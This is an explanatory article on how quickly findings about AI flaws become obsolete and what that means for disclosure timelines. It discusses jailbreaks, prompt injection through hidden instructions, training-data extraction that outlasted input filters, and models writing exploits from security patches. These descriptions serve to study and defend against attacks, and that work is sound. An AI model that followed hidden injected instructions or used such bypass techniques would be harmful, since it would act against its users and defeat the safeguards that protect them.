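# How quickly AI vulnerability findings become obsolete and what that means for disclosure

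## What is an AI vulnerability finding, and how can one go out of date?

An AI vulnerability finding is a documented claim that a specific AI system had a specific flaw on a specific date. Most recent findings concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. University researchers, security firms and the developers themselves test these systems for flaws and publish the results. Other people use those results to make decisions, such as whether to let a chatbot read company email or what to put in safety guidance. Meanwhile, developers keep changing the systems, often without changing their names.

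A vulnerability finding can go out of date when the flaw is fixed. A test that found no vulnerability can also go out of date, because a new attack or a more capable model can overturn the result. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that evaluations measure vulnerabilities "at a particular moment in time".

### Terms

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows the violation of a safety, security or use policy. This definition comes nearly word for word from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, and it requires neither an attacker nor any harm so far. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) instead defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends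 a good deal on how carefully the developer wrote that scope down.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the operator of a library assistant called Tansy forbids it to give away the endings of detective novels. If Tansy names the murderer in an ordinary plot summary, that is a flaw, even though nobody attacked it. Tansy has a vulnerability if a borrower can get it to cancel a late fee by quoting a loan that does not exist.

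A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. For Tansy, it might be a request worded to make it reveal the ending. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A transferable flaw affects models from more than one developer.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows against its user's interest. Suppose a reader's review in the library catalogue hides a line telling any AI to recommend the reviewer's own novel, and Tansy recommends it to everyone. NIST's guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the term more broadly. It calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct form, typed by the user. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of the guide had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The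 distinction affects who gets hurt, because the user is usually the person attempting a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a hidden instruction.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the responsible developer privately first and publishing after an agreed or fixed time. The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window, and the duty to keep quiet during it is the embargo. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contrasts this practice with direct disclosure, where the finder and vendor settle the matter privately and may tell nobody else, and with full disclosure, where the finder publishes, possibly without warning the vendor. Machine-learning researchers were slow to adopt coordinated disclosure. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm" in which attacks on algorithms were published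 with no warning to the people who built or used them, and Longpre and colleagues find that many jailbreaks still go straight to social media.

### The input, the technique and the weakness

A finding usually combines an exact input, a technique and an underlying weakness, and these can go out of date years apart. The input is the exact text the researcher typed. The technique is the idea behind that text, which someone else could put in different words. The weakness is the property of the system that let the technique work.

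The best-documented case began in 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data (*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*). They extracted several megabytes with about $200 of queries. In the strongest configuration, over 5 percent of the output consisted of verbatim runs of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data. The researchers distinguished the exploit, which was their particular attack, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised a lot of text and could be pushed out of its trained chat behaviour. They compared blocking only the exploit to using a website firewall that drops any request containing one suspicious phrase, which stops one attack but leaves the database behind it open to others.

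*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), by two security staff at the file-storage company Dropbox, reports that OpenAI's service was refusing inputs like the published ones by 4 January 2024. On 8 and 9 January, Breitenbach and Wood still extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a variant of those inputs. They reported the variant on 24 January and found it blocked on 29 January. The technique therefore kept working for at least a few days after the original inputs were filtered, and the later block shows only that the variant stopped working, not that the technique did.

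The weakness itself, memorisation, persisted long after the January 2024 filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, all newer than those in the 2023 work. Single runs recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak. Because these were different models, the result shows that the weakness recurred in later models, not that it survived in any one product. Across the eleven in-copyright books tested, most experiments recovered a tenth of the text or less.

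Prompt injection exploits a weakness that is even harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, explains that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. Programmers found a reliable fix for a similar confusion in databases, but The Record, a security news site, quoted the agency's view that prompt injection may well never get one. A single hidden instruction can therefore stop working in an afternoon while the underlying weakness remains.

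### Four ways of going out of date

A finding most obviously goes out of date when the developer fixes the flaw, which can happen quickly if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of such services usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem once the developer has fixed it. A reader who later tries the attack and fails cannot easily tell whether the flaw was fixed or the report was mistaken.

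A developer can also withdraw or replace the whole system. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and by 29 November the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series had disappeared from Claude's user interface. This does not show whether anyone repaired the flaw, and on 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems tested. Withdrawal is sometimes temporary. Iacono (2026) records in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that access to Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, had to be restored on 1 July. A finding about that model would have stopped applying to users and then applied again. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall every copy, so findings about such a model may never expire in this way.

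A finding can also go out of date when the product around the model changes. ChatGPT long had a weakness in how it displayed images, which a prompt injection could use to send private data to an outsider. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, described the remedy as an extra check before the chat window showed an image. The check reduced the risk of a leak but did not train the model to ignore hidden instructions. In an example from Iacono, Anthropic reported that requests that set off Fable 5's safeguards could go to a different model, Opus 4.8. A tester who recorded only the product's name might attribute one model's refusal to the other.

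Finally, a finding can go out of date without a change in any system if it is worded more broadly than the test supports. Iacono contrasts a dated observation, that GPT-4o "queried in September 2024" achieved a certain score, with the statement that large language models achieve it. The dated observation stays true, but that one test never supported the general statement and becomes weaker evidence for it with each new release. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how far a conclusion is still supported after such changes.

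This kind of overreach is common. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It found that 73.6 percent gave too little detail to identify the model precisely, and 47.2 percent extended results to models the researchers had not adequately tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked at other fields and estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts evaluating language models state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the date of the test.

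Precise names matter because behaviour differs between versions sold under one name. Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts against each of several dated versions of OpenAI's models and compared the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have bypassed a safeguard. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 4.63 percent on one version and 16.11 percent on a later one, so the older figure understated how often attacks succeeded on the later version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

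### The dates in the life of a finding

A finding has several dates. Researchers discover the flaw, report it privately and wait for a fix, which then has to reach every service running the model (the rollout). A preprint, a paper posted before peer review, may come out before or after the rollout. A journal article can follow, and later a clause in a law or an entry in a threat taxonomy, a published classification of the kinds of attack or failure a system may face.

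In ordinary software, the fix usually comes before public disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this order in 85.89 percent of the cases studied, while disclosure came first in 6.09 percent. With AI systems, the word "fix" can be ambiguous, since blocking one input may count as one. The following example shows a possible timeline for an invented jailbreak of Tansy.

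| Date | Event | What works on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Discovery: a researcher finds an input that makes Tansy 2 name the murderer | The input succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts |
| 10 March 2025 | Private report, opening a 90-day disclosure window | No change |
| 24 March 2025 | Fix: the developer adds a filter for that input | The input fails on the developer's site; reworded versions succeed in 30 of 100 attempts |
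| 19 May 2025 | Rollout ends: the last outside library service installs the filter | The input fails everywhere; reworded versions still succeed |
| 8 June 2025 | Preprint | Reworded versions still succeed |
| 15 September 2025 | Tansy 3 replaces Tansy 2 | The technique fails, but the new model has still memorised the endings |
| 20 February 2026 | Journal article | Nobody can repeat the test, because Tansy 2 has gone |
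| 2 November 2026 | A standards body lists "ending disclosure" in its taxonomy | A quite different technique gets the endings out of Tansy 3 |

The statement that Tansy 2 gave away endings in 80 of 100 attempts on 3 March 2025 remains true in every row. The status of the general claim "Tansy gives away endings" changes over time. It held in the spring of 2025, the known technique no longer supported it that autumn, and by November 2026 it held again for a reason the original researcher never saw. A reader of the taxonomy who assumed the flaw was current would be right partly by luck.

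The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, in this case the 56 days between the filter's release and its arrival at the last library. Hosted AI does not eliminate this gap. After OpenAI's service had stopped producing the 2023 leak, a tester at The Decoder still got similar odd output from GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. The tester did not confirm that the text came from the training data.

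Real discovery dates are less clear than Tansy's. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues noticed strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 but did not understand it until 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. In April 2023, Dropbox had come across what its engineers later judged to be a similar phenomenon, but they at first thought the model had made up the output. The finding was between four and seven months old when it became public, depending on which event counts as discovery.

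### Half-life as a rough measure

To compare such intervals it helps to have a number for how quickly attacks stop working. The half-life is the time after which half of a set of attacks no longer work. If the risk of failure stays constant from day to day, then

S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

where S(t) is the chance that an attack still works after time t, and h is the half-life in the same units. With a half-life of 60 days, half the attacks survive to day 60 and a quarter to day 120. At the end of a 90-day disclosure window, S is 2^(-1.5), or about 35 percent. The formula also runs backwards: if 30 of 100 attacks still work after 100 days, the implied half-life is about 58 days.

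The formula is a simplification, because fixes arrive in steps. A filter may stop 70 attacks in one day, and the next change may come four months later. During those months the formula shows a smooth decline that is not happening. "Works" also needs a definition. In the Harry Potter runs, the opening stage took 258 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Whether an attack that succeeds once in several thousand tries still counts as working depends on how many tries the attacker can make.

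Counting inputs and weaknesses together causes a larger error. Suppose half the attacks in a collection have a half-life of 10 days, and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 days because they exploit a weakness nobody knows how to fix. Half the collection will have failed by about day 49. With a half-life of 49 days, the formula predicts that one attack in a thousand will survive to day 490, but more than a third would. Despite the title, Iacono uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and does not estimate a universal rate of decay.

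## How long do disclosure and patching take in ordinary software?

The 90 days that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI in 2023 followed a custom from ordinary software security. Vendors and researchers had argued for more than two decades before 90 days became normal. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software, both announced much shorter disclosure windows. Their reason was that AI had changed how quickly attackers find bugs and exploit patches.

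### From CERT/CC to the 90-day norm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that disabled several thousand computers on the early internet. Administrators had no common place to report the flaws it used or to learn about fixes. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff privately passed reports from finders to vendors and published an advisory, usually once a fix existed. CERT/CC still does this, mainly when a vendor does not respond or when one bug affects many vendors.

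Many researchers came to distrust the arrangement because it set no deadline. A vendor could leave a bug unpatched for months while attackers who already knew about it kept exploiting it. From 1993, researchers could instead post the details to the mailing list Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code, so that vendors and users found out at the same time. Supporters of full disclosure argued that only publicity made vendors act, and that administrators could not defend against bugs they had never heard of. Vendors replied that publication helped far more attackers than defenders. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy", citing worms such as Code Red that had spread through published bugs.

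Disclosure deadlines were a compromise between publishing a bug immediately and waiting indefinitely for a patch. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. In 2010 Google's security staff proposed 60 days for critical bugs, and Project Zero chose 90 days when it started in 2014. Project Zero enforced its deadline even against large companies. In January 2015 it published a Windows bug two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, over Microsoft's objections. A month later it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch about to ship. Many other finders adopted the 90-day deadline. These deadlines differed by up to a factor of two, and each was a judgement about how much pressure vendors could bear.

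### What the length of a window depends on

How long a finder should wait depends on the time to fix, the chance of rediscovery and the patch gap.

Time to fix is the time a vendor needs to understand the report, write a repair and test it. If the window closes sooner, everyone learns of a bug that has no patch. Rediscovery is a reason for haste, because on each day of silence an attacker may find the same bug and use it against people who have had no warning. If the daily risk is constant, the chance that somebody else finds the bug within t days is

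R(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the risk per day. Suppose the chance over 90 days is 1 percent. Cutting the window to 30 days lowers it to about 0.3 percent, which hardly justifies publishing before a fix is ready. If the chance over 90 days is 30 percent, the same cut lowers it to about 11 percent, and the case for a short window is much better.

The patch gap matters because attackers can find the bug by comparing the patched version with the old one. Users who have not yet installed the patch may therefore be in more danger than before it came out. Some finders hold back the technical details for a few weeks after the patch, but this protects users only if attackers need that long to work out the bug themselves.

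### How long zero-days used to last

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long vulnerabilities remain zero-days. They had rare access to a private vulnerability research group's records of more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times, 40 percent of these were still unknown to the public.

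The average life expectancy of unknown zero-day flaws was 6.9 years. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

The study's best-known median, 22 days, is the time needed to develop a working exploit once someone has found the bug. SiliconANGLE incorrectly presented it as the average time before attackers exploit a zero-day. A constant-risk curve with an average lifetime of 6.9 years gives a median lifetime of about 4.8 years. The curve predicts an upper quartile of 9.6 years, close to the reported 9.5, but a lower quartile of 2.0 years, compared with the reported 1.5, so 4.8 is only a rough guide.

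For disclosure, the risk in the first 90 days matters more than the average lifetime. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts this risk at less than 1 percent and infers that prompt disclosure had fairly small benefits. The constant-risk curve would give about 3.5 percent, so either new bugs were unusually safe or the two figures count different events. Even at 3.5 percent, a vendor that took three months took little risk. The dataset was also small and possibly unusual, according to the article. Ablon and Bogart counted bugs that became public, but critics of secrecy worry more about an attacker who finds the same bug and keeps it secret.

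Evidence from 2026 suggests that the risk of rediscovery has risen a lot, but it doesn't include a rate comparable to RAND's. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more frequent rediscovery as models improve, and argues that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. Faster searching raises the risk of rediscovery only if different searchers find the same bugs. In August 2026, two organisations reported the same underlying problem in PHP, the language behind most websites, on the same day.

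### From patch to exploit in hours

Security researchers call a vulnerability an N-day once it is public and some users have yet to install the patch. Attackers used to need considerable time to exploit one. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed bug took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. These examples come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 8 June. The study examined how much Anthropic's models could shorten that time.

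For the first test, the researchers took 18 security patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. They gave six Claude models the public code change and the software from before and after it, but no access to the internet or the original bug report. Each model had three attempts per patch. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right bug. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that ran its own code.

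The second test used 21 patches to the core of Windows. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. All 21 bugs dated from after the models' training data ended. A model succeeded if it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine.

| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes by Mythos Preview, the strongest model | 14 | 18 |
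| Time to its first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to its last crash | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Crashes by Opus 4.8, a public model | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. Progress between models was also quick, as Opus 4.5 could crash Firefox from only 2 of the 18 patches.

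The study leaves out some of an attacker's work, such as finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. On Firefox, the models attacked only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows bugs help only an attacker who already has access to the machine. Anthropic also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the study. But writing the exploit was the step that used to need scarce experts, and it now takes less time than most organisations need to install an update.

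Xiao and colleagues also give rollout times for two of the faster cases. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts a fix in its public source code before it ships the finished release, and the median wait was 19 days for the patches in the study. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had one working exploit 18 days before the repaired browser came out. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to send a patch to 90 percent of a company's enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. Business software often takes many weeks or months to patch.

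Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A company that used the ratings to decide which patches to delay would have been vulnerable to that attack.

### The windows announced in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced the "90 + 30" rule it had followed since 2021. Under the old rule, a vendor that patched within 90 days got 30 more days for users to install the patch before Project Zero published the details. Under the new rule, called "Full X", Project Zero publishes the details X days after reporting the vulnerability, whether or not the vendor has patched it. X is currently 90, so if a vendor patches on day 90, the details now come out that day instead of on day 120. The current rule is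 slightly more generous to quicker vendors, since a patch on day 47 now leads to publication on day 90 instead of day 77. When X falls to 60, the details in that case will come out on day 60.

Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November, for bugs it reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
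| Extra time after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |
| Bug already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Bug that is very hard to fix | Rare exceptions | A timetable worked out with the vendor |

Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, down from 30. Its old deadline did not always hold, as some serious bugs were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts five exceptions in 12 years. According to Silvanovich, these include Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

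Both organisations argue that a bug no longer stays private for three months. Anthropic adds that models can help write fixes, so vendors should need less time. They disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and argues that withholding details for another month gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic keeps a 30-day wait, although its own researchers produced the best evidence that attackers don't need the written details. The wait may still slow down people without access to a strong model. In the June tests, Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits and none on Windows. That benefit shrinks as stronger models become widely available.

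Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero gives every bug the same window because, Silvanovich argues, severity changes how much damage a bug can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic allows less time for serious bugs, which seems natural if the aim is to limit expected damage, because the same chance of rediscovery means more expected harm when the bug is critical. Publishing a critical bug before the patch is ready also does more harm, so severity alone cannot determine how long the window should be. Severity is more useful for deciding what an overstretched vendor should repair first, and Anthropic's two deadlines are a reasonable guide for that.

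The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three objections. Their main one was that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed bugs while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected strict deadlines to pull engineers away from worse bugs reported by others and towards Project Zero's reports. Their third objection was that a vendor that saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

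Project Zero responded with the gradual schedule. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit and describes the steps as challenging but realistic. The schedule answers the objection about sudden change and partly answers the one about giving up. It does little to address the worry about priorities, which will get worse as the deadline shortens unless vendors can fix everything quickly, as Silvanovich hopes they eventually will.

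Small open-source projects are the least able to speed up. Anthropic says it will send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. Project Zero has stopped making publication depend on whether a bug counts as fixed. Settling that often took several rounds of messages per bug, which became unmanageable as the number of bugs grew.

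### The PHP embargo of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites. In 2026 its maintainers had to fix two critical vulnerabilities, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one vulnerability in 2024 while fixing something else. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team could not agree on one. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

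On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that the old problem allowed a complete takeover, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The two searches were somewhat connected because OpenAI had paid for Calif's audit, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). The security company Wiz reported more ways to exploit the problem 13 days later.

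Most of the dates below come from the foundation and from Daubois's *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 0 | Calif and OpenAI report the problem |
| 27 August | 16 | The PHP team opens a private advisory |
| 25 September | 45 | A developer submits the fix for review |
| 17 October | 67 | Amazon's decoy servers record the first attempted attack |
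| 18 October | 68 | The fix reaches its final form |
| 20 October | 70 | The embargo leaks |
| 21 October | 71 | PHP releases the patches |
| 28 October | 78 | An attacker first breaks into one of GreyNoise's decoy servers |

The embargo was due to end on 22 October. On 20 October, an anonymous post about the bugs appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The post was deleted, but screenshots remained. Tom's Hardware reports in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that a forum user later said they had not known about the restrictions. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the bugs were real. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The PHP team moved the release up by a day but could not publish immediately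 because it was still packaging the fix.

The leak helped defenders less than it might have. Daubois, who works on the PHP security team, found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most widely repeated stopgap applied to only one of the two bugs. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that the official advisory listed first for the other bug.

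Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a software distributor with an advance copy of the patch, published it before the official release. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while all other PHP users were still waiting for it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Amazon's record of an attempted attack on 17 October gives Lorenc some support in hindsight. But nobody knows whether that attempt would have worked on a real server, or whether the attacker had seen leaked details or found the bug independently.

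Attackers reacted to the release within minutes. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the 10 hours before it, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after, and millions by late that evening. Successful attacks were much rarer. Riley reports that by 22 October the security company Defiant had seen no confirmed break-in across more than 5 million WordPress sites.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks by 26 October on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to exploit. By then, the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the bugs. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that two of the 209,276 attempts on its own decoys by 28 October succeeded.

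The most serious report came that same day, when Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, wrote that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls across four countries and reached a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, still judged that the embargo had largely worked, because the biggest web hosts had their fixes before the public did. Whittaker also credited luck, because the bugs were hard to exploit. The week between the patch and the first break-in GreyNoise reported suggests that treating the time to exploit as zero is too pessimistic for some bugs, even when attackers have AI.

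This case fits poorly with the new disclosure windows. The fix took 71 days from the August report, which is within 90 days. A 60-day window would have made the details public on 10 October, eight days before the fix was final, and a 30-day window on 10 September, 15 days before the developer submitted it for review. A stricter deadline would probably not have saved much time, since the foundation's security staff had made the bug their top priority from the first day and eventually worked through weekends. The repair touched 390 files. A case like this would need one of Project Zero's rare exceptions or one of Anthropic's separate timetables. The 2024 delay, however, shows what can happen without any deadline.

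The length of the embargo made no difference for many servers. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Patched servers were not necessarily safe for long. On 23 November, 33 days after the release, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP bug that opened the same route to attackers.

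## How old are the AI systems in published research?

The disclosure windows that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November 2026 run from 30 to 90 days. Research papers on AI models take much longer to appear. In journal articles published in 2026 that compared language models, the newest model had been out for a median of 569 days when the article went online. Several studies from 2026 measured this delay, mainly in medicine. No published study appears to have measured it for papers on jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the evidence for security research is indirect.

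### How far behind the papers are

The 569-day figure comes from *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), which covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with one another or with a standard such as human performance. Across all years and types of publication, the median model age was 474 days, or 15.6 months, and a quarter of the publications had a model age of more than 721 days.

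The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. This trend is less certain than the overall figure. Chatbots were too new in 2023 for papers published that year to test old ones. Gabashvili also took nearly all the 2023 and 2024 papers from existing reviews and nearly all the 2026 papers from new searches.

Despite the dip in 2026, papers were not catching up with new models. Among publications on models with an identifiable successor, the share that came out after the developer had released a newer model in the same line rose from 68.9 percent in 2023 to 97 percent in 2026. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), which covers more than 108,000 papers citing 62 language models, found that each later release year was associated with a 23 percent shorter period of active use in research. At that rate, a model released three years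 after another would stay in use for less than half as long.

A cheap model and a flagship released on the same day can differ a lot in ability, so Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in capability instead of days. They found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested a named language model, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They could score 12,668 of these on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each scored paper, they compared the best model it tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

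The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best available model. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between papers and the best available model grew by about 4 points a year. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast.

The size of this gap depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Few papers give the date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rose to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scored model, the median was 3.52. Researchers who record dates may also be more careful to choose a current model, so 3.52 is probably too low for the literature as a whole, and the 180-day figure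 of 10.45 may well be too high. The gap was positive and growing under every assumption.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) looked only at medicine in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, and found 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. They could calculate a delay for the 5,775 that named a suitable model in the title or abstract. The mean delay rose from about four months at the start of the period to about eighteen at the end.

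Some of that rise occurred because a model that nobody updates gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families, the mean delay would have reached 33 months. They offset 56 percent of the drift by switching to newer models, but the delay still grew.

The health-related papers in Gabashvili's collection had a median model age of 14.2 months. Gabashvili notes that Kim, Landman and Sundaram reported the same median for a separate set of 5,343 medical publications.

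Iacono found a shorter delay, with a median of 281 days in 40 papers from the year to July 2026. Iacono picked the papers by hand to cover many tasks and types of publication, so the median describes only those papers, not the field. The audit's individual cases are more useful. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

### Why faster peer review would not close the gap

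Many journals print the date on which they received a manuscript. Gabashvili used it to split model age into two parts:

A = B + D

where A is model age at publication, B is model age when the journal received the manuscript, and D is the time from receipt to publication. For the 545 articles with usable dates, the median of B was 299 days and the median of D was 137. In 77.4 percent of the articles, B was the longer part.

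Faster review could do little to get articles published before the tested model has a successor. Of the 545 articles, 538 tested a model with a known successor, and 494 of those were published after the successor was released. In 398 of the 494 cases, or 80.6 percent, the successor was already available when the journal received the manuscript. In the other 96, it was released during review or production. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, 74 percent of the 538 would still have appeared after the successor, compared with the actual 92 percent.

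Review time accounts for even less of the delay in articles with the oldest models. Gabashvili compared the quarter of journal articles that used the oldest models to the quarter that used the newest. The average difference in model age was 719 days, and 606 of those days had built up before the journal received the manuscript.

These figures probably understate the total time spent in peer review. If two journals reject a manuscript before a third one publishes it, all the time it spent at the first two counts as part of B. Using the medians, review would become the larger part if earlier rejections accounted for about 81 of the 299 days, but the dates do not show how often that happened. Also, only about a third of the journal articles had a receipt date, and journals that print one may not be typical.

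It is also unclear what else takes up the time before submission. Researchers may need ethics approval, or months to collect data and write. Gabashvili found no clear sign that more complex evaluations used older models. Models had a median age of 314.5 days in papers with human judges and 261 days in those with automated evaluations, but the difference could be due to chance. Formatting takes too little time to matter, with a median of 14 hours per manuscript in a survey that Gabashvili cites.

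Researchers also often start with an old or weak model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, yet Gringras and Salahshoor counted 810 papers from 2025, out of 8,775, whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of those papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the study treated as GPT-3.5, so the true number may be lower. In 4,014 papers from the whole period, the researchers could have used a stronger model that the same developer released within about three months of the one they tested. Price and access are plausible reasons, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure them.

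### Preprints, journal articles and randomised trials

Preprints test newer models than journal articles do, and randomised trials test some of the oldest. The table gives the median model age in each study.

| | Preprints | Journal articles | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | 218 days | 504.5 days | No separate figure |
| Iacono | 56 days | 395 days | No separate figure |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 3 months | No separate figure | 21 months |

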